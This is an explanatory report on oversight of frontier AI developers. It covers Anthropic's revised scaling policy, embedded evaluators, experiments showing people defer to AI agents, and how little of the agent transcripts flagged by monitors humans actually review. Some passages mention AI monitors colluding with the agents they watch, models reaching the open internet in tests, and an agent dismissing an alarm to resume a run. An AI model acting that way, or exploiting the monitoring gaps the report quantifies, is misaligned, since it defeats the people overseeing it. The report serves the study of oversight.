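The marks for Anthropic apply to a policy it has since replaced. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had already committed the company to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

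On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It kept some narrower promises, such as to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

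The rewrite had mixed results for the board and the Trust. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Trust used to receive the safety papers before a deployment went ahead. Now the officers must share them "promptly" after approving the Risk Report, but this does not require deployment to wait. The board and the Trust can, however, now refuse approval when the argument depends on rivals' behaviour. Anthropic must also disclose every redaction in the public report, though it promises only to try to give a brief justification. SaferAI's score of 75 per cent for go/no-go protocols might well fall if it graded the new version, because the decision was previously tied to fixed levels and now relies more on argument.

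Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks as a result. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Neither company explained its changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, Amodei announced in an essay that the company was delaying a training run without waiting for other developers to do the same. It had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the essay as the sequel to one from September that called for AI development to slow down.

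*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives his reasons. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security, to protect the weights against theft, and better alignment, which means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. It wanted time to work on both. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

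It is less clear who decided, because Amodei writes "we" throughout the passage and names nobody. Under the company's policy, the decision belonged to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They may have consulted the board, but they did not need its permission to wait. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if no rule requires it.

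The same two people could have started the run in November. The policy sets no general security or alignment standard for new training runs, and the promise to delay when Anthropic is far ahead would have been hard to apply in the close race Amodei describes. A decision to go ahead would have needed approval from the board and the Trust only if it relied heavily on comparisons with rivals. Otherwise they could have objected, but their objection would not have been binding under the policy. Outside evaluators could have criticised the decision, and the public might have learned of it from them, but nobody outside the company had the authority to prevent it.

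The announcement meets three of the four tests that Rosenbacke and colleagues apply to a company's claims about control. It gives a date, includes numbers that others could check, and describes a stop that the company has used, but it does not identify the person who made the decision. The passage also does not say how much security and alignment must improve before the run can begin, which the four tests do not cover. In January Anthropic will have to judge whether it has met its own standard, and an outsider who has only the passage will find it hard to dispute that judgment.

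The delay was an easy test of the policy because Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to wait. It shows that Anthropic can hold back an expensive training run when its leader chooses to, but it is still unknown whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could have insisted on the delay if Amodei had wanted to train.

Amodei announced two other restrictions in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The second rule covers internal deployment, which most frameworks treat lightly, and is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But Anthropic imposed the rule on itself and could presumably drop it on its own.

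Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, a December 2026 piece by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If both are right, a company that stops alone loses weeks to its competitors but delays dangerous capabilities by only days. The exact estimate is not very reliable because it depends on a model of how the race will develop, but the difference in scale supports Anthropic's argument that one company cannot do much by pausing alone.

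### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

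OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Each has an agreed area to examine, so its view may be narrower than that of METR's staff at Anthropic. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

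The right to publish is an improvement on the frameworks of a year earlier. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies at 0 per cent on committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings. The value of the right will still depend heavily on how much is redacted, since redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in the earlier assessment that Pistillo and colleagues described.

None of these evaluators can stop a company from going ahead. Suppose METR's staff concluded in January that Anthropic had not improved its security enough to start the delayed training run. They could tell the officers and, after any redactions, the public. Customers or politicians might then pressure the company, but Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still start the run the same day. In Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge the company, but any consequences would have to come from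 others.

Amodei would like the law to require evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this among the November essay's principles for legislation, along with a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A law could make it harder for a company to end the evaluators' access after an unwelcome report, but it would not by itself give them authority to overrule the company.

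### A supervisor who could halt the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies have borrowed the least important part of bank supervision, which is access. A bank supervisor can see the bank's records, but it also has funding the bank cannot withhold, an established process for escalating from a question to an order, and the power to act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a payment to shareholders. An evaluator with access and a right to publish lacks all three and is closer to an auditor.

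Their alternative is an independent team inside each frontier developer. All participating companies would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. The team would take any concern first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop the work would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss them.

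The supervisor could stop only the actions on a short public list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a certain amount of computing power, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. If Halden's model had been capable enough for its release to be on the list, Mara Lind would still have made the company's decision, but a supervisor who shared Petra Nowak's concern about the small test could have held the release while Halden ran a thousand requests.

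The proposal's rules for stopping a release include a standard of evidence, a quick appeal, and an emergency stop that expires unless the independent body extends it. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues base this requirement on the 2023 collapse of the bank Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. A supervisor that is afraid to stop a release may be little more effective than an evaluator without the power to do so.

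One objection is that the supervisor would lack expertise. The people best able to judge a frontier model usually work for the companies that build them, have worked there, or hope to. The supervisor would also need the company's help to interpret what it saw. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and propose outside technical advice and a waiting period before anyone moves between jobs at the supervisor and the company. The evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI weaken the objection somewhat, because the companies evidently believe that METR's staff can understand the evidence. But if those evaluators could halt a project, engineers might speak less freely to them.

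The expertise problem makes it more likely that the supervisor will be captured, gradually coming to serve the company. Even without bribery, the company might negotiate so many exceptions to the supervisor's access that they cover everything important, or set the thresholds on the list so high that no model reaches them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the pension. A common fund prevents one company from punishing its own supervisor, but it gives less protection if all the contributors want weaker supervision. So it seems more important that the companies neither appoint the independent body nor write its rules.

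Companies are likely to worry most about competition. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the power to stop work take effect only once enough developers had signed, just as some treaties take effect only after a set number of countries ratify them. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could also refuse to deal with developers that stayed out. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this arrangement would bind only willing companies and that lasting supervision needs a law. Even an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

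The objection is much stronger against long stops than short ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic voluntarily gave up six weeks, roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A two-week emergency stop would take a third as long. An open-ended halt could use up the whole lead, and no company is likely to let an outsider order one unless its competitors do the same.

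Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them, and who must hear about the override. This is a smaller step that a company can take on its own in the meantime. Anthropic's policy already contains much of this information. To complete the map, the company would have to name its Responsible Scaling Officer in it, explain what happens when that officer and the chief executive disagree, and state whether the board can reverse their decision.

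## Do human approvers catch bad proposals?

Human approval is a safeguard only if the approver can recognize a bad proposal. In experiments, people often fail to do so, especially when an AI system has prepared the options. No frontier developer seems to have published a test of how well the executives who approve its releases spot bad proposals, so the evidence comes from people who make smaller decisions, such as data analysts, recruiters and lenders.

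### The coin-flip trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to advise the board of an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every member or close it. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for about an hour.

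*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make before making a recommendation. They could measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and compare how farms changed over time or their levels after a statistical adjustment. They could study only the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and weight the farms equally or by production. Both options were defensible each time, but the choice could decide the outcome, because the board wanted a productivity gain of 3 to 4 per cent and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

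For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence.

A fifth coin flip set the agent's position on the final recommendation. Its effect was only 17 points, which could have been chance. But the analysts had already settled much of the answer. Someone who knew only the first four coin flips could have correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common answer.

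More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them suspected that anyone had fixed the agent's position in advance.

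The trial used one task and synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These weaknesses could change the exact figure, but they are unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

The agent's orders to argue for one side matter more, because most agents have no such orders. Agents still have preferences without them, however. When the researchers ran the agent without those orders, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. If two officers consult the same model before signing separately, their judgements may therefore not be fully independent.

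Strictly speaking, the trial did not measure whether people catch bad proposals, because neither option was wrong. The absence of a wrong option also makes the influence harder for a later reviewer to find. A reviewer checking the finished analyses for mistakes could have approved them all without noticing that a coin flip had determined most of the choices.

### Why people defer

Automation bias is partly a reasonable habit that people carry too far. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people sensibly hand over more decisions to an AI when they believe it is accurate, but adjust that belief too slowly. After seeing how the AI performed, they changed their estimate only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. An approver who has learned to trust an agent may keep trusting it for some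 time after its work gets worse.

Whoever drafts the options has an advantage, even when no AI is involved. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), whom Pistillo and colleagues cite, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. A busy superior usually accepts what a better-informed subordinate proposes. In the coin-flip trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77 per cent of the decisions, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned in a meeting pulls later estimates towards it. The agent's position probably had more influence because the analysts had not yet formed their own.

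Experience gives only limited protection. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which false listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. In another, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the AI agent's influence in the 2026 trial.

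Time pressure makes deference worse because finding a fault takes longer than accepting a summary. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for the operator to use any formal authority to intervene. But the analysts had about an hour for their task and still deferred, so more time alone is unlikely to be enough.

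People may also lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. A similar loss seems possible at AI companies, where the senior staff who approve research may no longer do much of it themselves.

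### Recruiters and lenders who ignored the AI

In a large 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but a discriminatory system still influenced them.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. They paid the recruiters according to how many sums the chosen person had solved, and the bankers according to how much money that person had returned.

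About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which disregarded gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed both groups that saw AI grades how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

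Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals deciding without an AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women.

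An approver can therefore reject many recommendations and still let a systematic fault through, because the rejections may fall on the wrong ones. A company that counts overrides as evidence of vigilance could easily be misled. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

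HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices also reflected the bias of AI suggestions in a University of Washington experiment. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They gave four of the candidates equal qualifications, with names and memberships that signalled race.

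The task probably explains much of the difference between 86 and 55 per cent. Recruiters and bankers already have views about good applicants, and the AI gave them only a table of grades. The analysts had no settled view about how to measure a farm's productivity, and their agent did the work with them and generated arguments throughout. A senior person reading a long safety case drafted by agents seems closer to the analysts' position.

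### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms in government. He found that most evidence contradicted the policies' central assumption that people could do the supervising expected of them.

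If Green is right, requiring human review gives false assurance. An agency can buy a faulty or controversial system and dismiss objections by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The review makes the system look legitimate without improving it. If the system causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the official for not intervening.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency could not count the oversight as a safeguard. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The article in The Parliament Magazine similarly argued, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, that the Act should require tests of human oversight. Article 14 as adopted requires providers to help overseers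 stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

One answer to Green is that weak oversight may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches 7 out of 10 bad proposals prevents 7 mistakes, provided everyone else works as carefully as before. But if engineers check less because they expect the reviewer to find faults, the company could make more bad decisions than it would without a reviewer. Few experiments measure this effect, so neither side can settle the point with the present evidence.

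Defenders of sign-off can also say that catching errors is only part of its purpose. A signature identifies someone who must explain the decision, even if that person missed the fault. But Green's worry about blame applies here too, because a company may find it convenient to blame someone who never had a real chance of noticing the problem.

Green's argument also fits government purchasing better than it fits model releases. A government office can usually refuse to buy a system for scoring benefit claims and carry on as before, but an AI developer has to decide whether to release a model, and if no person decides, the choice will fall to an agent or a default. His demand for evidence still makes sense for developers. Under it, a developer could keep the human decision but could not cite it as protection in a safety case until it had measured how well its approvers catch bad proposals.

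### Testing an approver with planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to mix flawed proposals in with real ones to test whether approvers catch them. Airports and clinical laboratories in the United States already undergo similar tests. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but does not disclose to them, or face sanctions.

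Suppose Halden, the invented developer, tests an approver who reviews changes to its agent monitoring. Over several months she receives 200 proposals, 40 of which contain a planted flaw, such as an exception that would stop the monitor from reading certain files.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a planted flaw | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Sound proposals | 16 | 144 | 160 |

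The miss rate is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. Halden also needs the second row, because an approver who rejected everything would miss nothing. This approver rejected 16 of the 160 sound proposals, or 10 per cent. Those rejections cause delay, but the rate suggests that she was reading the proposals.

Forty flaws give only a rough estimate of her miss rate. If they are a fair sample of the flaws she might meet, the standard error of the 30 per cent miss rate is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40, or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 16 to 44 per cent. Four hundred flaws with the same miss rate would narrow the range to about 25 to 35 per cent.

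Her real miss rate is probably higher, because people who suspect a test usually read more carefully. Suppose 10 of the 40 flaws were clumsy enough for her to recognise as plants, and she caught all 10. If she caught 18 of the other 30, she missed 12 of the flaws that seemed real, or 40 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate how much people detect in normal work.

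How often flaws occur also affects how many people catch. In a laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Halden's approver met a flaw in every fifth proposal, presumably far more often than in ordinary work. Planting flaws may therefore keep her alert as well as test her, but her score would then apply only while the planting continued.

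A fake weapon can't hurt anyone if the screener misses it, but a planted proposal could switch off part of the monitoring if an approver accepts it. Halden would therefore need a way to intercept planted proposals after approval. It would also have to tell the approver soon afterwards which ones were planted. The planted flaws would need to resemble the dangerous ones, because an approver who reliably catches missing test results might still not notice that an agent had chosen a misleading test.

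Apollo Research has planted failures in records of agents' activity to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no comparable published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

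### Which changes have evidence behind them

These experiments best support fixing the system before it reaches the approver. Gaudeul and colleagues randomly assigned people to the fair or the generic AI, so there is good evidence that the AI's design caused the difference in gender bias. The fair AI did not remove bias over nationality, and people still acted on their own preferences. A better system helped partly because it depended less on the overseer noticing a fault.

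By contrast, professionals who read a warning that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate followed it just as readily as others followed the fair AI. General education about AI doesn't look promising either, since *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that AI literacy had no reliable effect on how much people delegated. In the University of Washington experiment, however, bias fell by 13 per cent if participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. Such a test might help with hiring, but there is no obvious equivalent for a decision about a training run.

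Many people recommend that approvers write down their own view before they see the AI's. The coin-flip trial gives this only modest support. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The other 40 per cent kept their view, which is better than the overall figure but still a weak safeguard. The comparison is also imperfect, because analysts who spoke first may have had stronger views.

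Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for every option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. Turner would want a signer to be able to explain how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. Both ideas address how the agent influenced people in this trial: it argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose another. The trial did not measure the effect of either idea, so a company that adopts them should test whether they work.

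Removing the AI might increase ordinary mistakes. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, and the unaided analysts took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using AI. There were only 11 unaided analysts, though, and according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. Even so, a gap that large suggests the same agent can reduce coding errors while quietly taking over the judgement calls.

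### From routine cases to a model release

A release decision differs from these experiments in ways that should help the approver. Someone like Mara Lind at Halden has weeks instead of an hour, knows the subject, and can question the people who ran the tests. A formal challenger may have told her what is wrong with the proposal. The stakes may also make her more careful, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people are especially reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions.

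Other differences make Lind's job harder. A recruiter who makes hundreds of decisions could learn from the results, although the professionals in the European experiment complained that they got no feedback. Lind makes only a few release decisions a year and may never learn which of her approvals turned out well only by luck. She is also under more commercial pressure. Because she does not do the analysis herself, she depends on choices that other people and their agents made months earlier.

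The coin-flip trial is most worrying on this last point. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a small and uncertain effect, but its influence on the earlier choices largely determined the result. Suppose an agent at Halden had persuaded the testers to use 100 requests instead of 1,000, to write them all in English and to count a partial answer as a refusal. Each choice might be defensible, and Lind could judge the final figure entirely independently, yet the agent would still have had more influence on the release than she did. Testing only the final approver would miss this, so the people who choose the tests need testing as well.

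Halden can't easily use planted flaws to measure Lind herself. If she handled 12 real decisions a year and Halden added four fake ones, collecting 40 results would take ten years. Even a perfect score in the first year would be weak evidence, because an approver who misses half of all flaws would still catch four out of four about one time in sixteen. Halden would also have trouble hiding a fake release from her, because the whole company knows which models are nearly ready.

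An announced exercise would be more practical. Halden could alter the evidence in some files from old releases and ask several senior people to decide each case separately. They would know it was a test, so they would probably do better than in a real review. But if they missed the altered evidence even when they were looking for it, Halden would have good reason to doubt that they would find it in a real file shortly before a launch.

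## What is left of human approval when AI agents do the research?

People at the leading AI companies still make the largest decisions, but agents now do most of the work behind those decisions and nearly all of the monitoring. Human approval can remain useful if a company asks people to approve only a few decisions and lets them test the evidence without relying on the agents that produced it. Companies are under pressure to relax both conditions, because every hour a person spends checking slows them down.

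### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research and development to agents inside the companies. They divide it into work, review and decisions. Work includes writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the signal that rewards a model during training. Review means watching other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decisions include choosing which experiments to run and authorising critical steps such as a release. The handoff is complete when agents build their own successors and no person directs, does, reviews or authorises any of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

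Competition pushes all three parts towards automation because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose agents reduce 80 days of a 100-day project to almost nothing. The other 20 days are human work, so the project is about five times as fast. Cutting the human work to 10 days makes the project about ten times as fast as it was originally, and cutting it to 5 days makes it about twenty times as fast. Each human step therefore becomes more tempting to remove as the others disappear.

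When AI agents do the work, human review becomes the slowest step, and if review were automated too, human decisions would become the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the constraint at Anthropic. Anthropic has also predicted that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. A company that believes this cannot count on catching up later if it slows down, so it will find it hard to keep its human reviewers unless its rivals keep theirs.

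### What it means for Claude to "lead"

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. By November 2026 it had passed 90 per cent, according to a company announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of the thinking is Claude's rather than people's.

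Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

The word "leads" comes from a scale of automation in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI is fully autonomous). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", an agent does most of the task from start to finish after a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work is at level 3 or above, and the company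 reports none of the work it measured at level 5.

A person therefore still approves the work that Claude leads. The figure does not support Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. Elsewhere in the same report, they find that people still control the consequential decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues are right, however, that a company-wide percentage of agent-led tasks can hide large differences between lines of research. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has 20 lines of equal size. If agents led a quarter of the tasks in every line, people would be closely involved in all of them. If agents led every task in five lines and none in the other fifteen, the total would still be 25 per cent, but five lines would be running with little human judgement. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report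 any line in which agents lead every task.

Outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up researchers more than replacing them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A summary by Globaia adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses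 heavy redactions, so outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions.

### Fifty transcripts a week

People have handed much more of the review work to AI. Anthropic keeps a transcript of what each agent working inside the company does. AI monitors read the transcripts and flag those that might show harmful behaviour. Other AI tools filter and summarise the flags, and people read a small selection.

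Pistillo and colleagues use two Anthropic publications to estimate how small that selection is. *Measurements* reports that the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or roughly one to two in every thousand. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) reports that people review about 50 a week.

| | At one flag per thousand | At two flags per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts per week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
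| All transcripts per week | 100 million | 50 million |
| Transcripts a person reads per week | 50 | 50 |
| Share that a person reads | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

The calculation assumes that the flag rate, the number of flags and the number of human reviews all come from the same monitoring at about the same time. It covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers reading what their own agents have written. OpenAI's figures imply a higher but still low rate, with between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' transcripts going on to further review.

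Reading only a tiny share of transcripts would be acceptable if the AI filters chose the right ones. At Anthropic, people read one flag in 2,000, and they cannot correct a fault that the filters never pass on. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

More human reading would help only up to a point. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, the 100,000 flagged transcripts would keep about 420 people busy full-time. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that, although many of the flags may be false alarms. Reading all the transcripts would take more than 200,000 people. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, describes a search on this scale, too large for any human team, in which Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests where models had reached the open internet.

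Reading a random sample would not solve the problem either. A common statistical rule is that after *n* clean results in a random sample, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. If Anthropic's reviewers read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, their 2,600 clean results would put the upper limit at about 0.12 per cent. Among 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow almost 58,000 bad ones a week. People therefore need automated monitoring to find rare misconduct, and some other reason to trust that monitoring.

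That reason is still weak. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report, and their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But they agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. If they are right, the case for relying on so little human review will weaken as the models improve.

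### From a flag to a stopped run

The speed of oversight matters as well as its coverage, because an agent can keep working after a monitor flags it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy.

In an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped 2.5 hours after that, so about nine-tenths of the total time passed after human review began. The reviewer may have needed hours to understand the problem, or to reach someone who could stop the run. One incident, which OpenAI chose to disclose, cannot establish what usually happens.

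A company could shorten the last delay by pausing the agent first and investigating afterwards. A monitor could trigger the pause without waiting for a person, because letting a monitor stop a run is much less dangerous than letting it approve one. Pistillo and colleagues note that long delays could push companies in this direction, and want them to report separately any flags that agents resolve without human review. The main risk is in the restart, because if an agent can dismiss the alarm and resume the run, people no longer control the pause or the decision to continue.

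A serious incident could also produce thousands of flags at once. If it produced 5,000 and people continued to review 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could plausibly work faster in an emergency. At ten minutes a flag, about 21 people could read all 5,000 in a week. The 100-week estimate therefore reflects current capacity, which a company could expand by training reserve reviewers before an incident.

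### What the companies keep for people

The companies say much more about the importance of human oversight than about which decisions they will never delegate. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it plans to consider human approval for some decisions, but did not name them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, states the aim more strongly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that AI developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and developing its own successors. OpenAI has warned that, without care, people might become unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

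Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies give the largest decisions to people, including Anthropic's two officers and OpenAI's leadership and board committee. Pistillo and colleagues ask for a firmer commitment, a list of decisions that will stay with people however capable agents become. Without such a list, a company could hand these decisions to agents as soon as they seemed to make better ones than its executives.

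Human approval is easiest to imagine for the choice of research questions and experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says humans have an advantage in research judgement "for now". People are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But this describes what agents can do in 2026 and may not hold in 2027.

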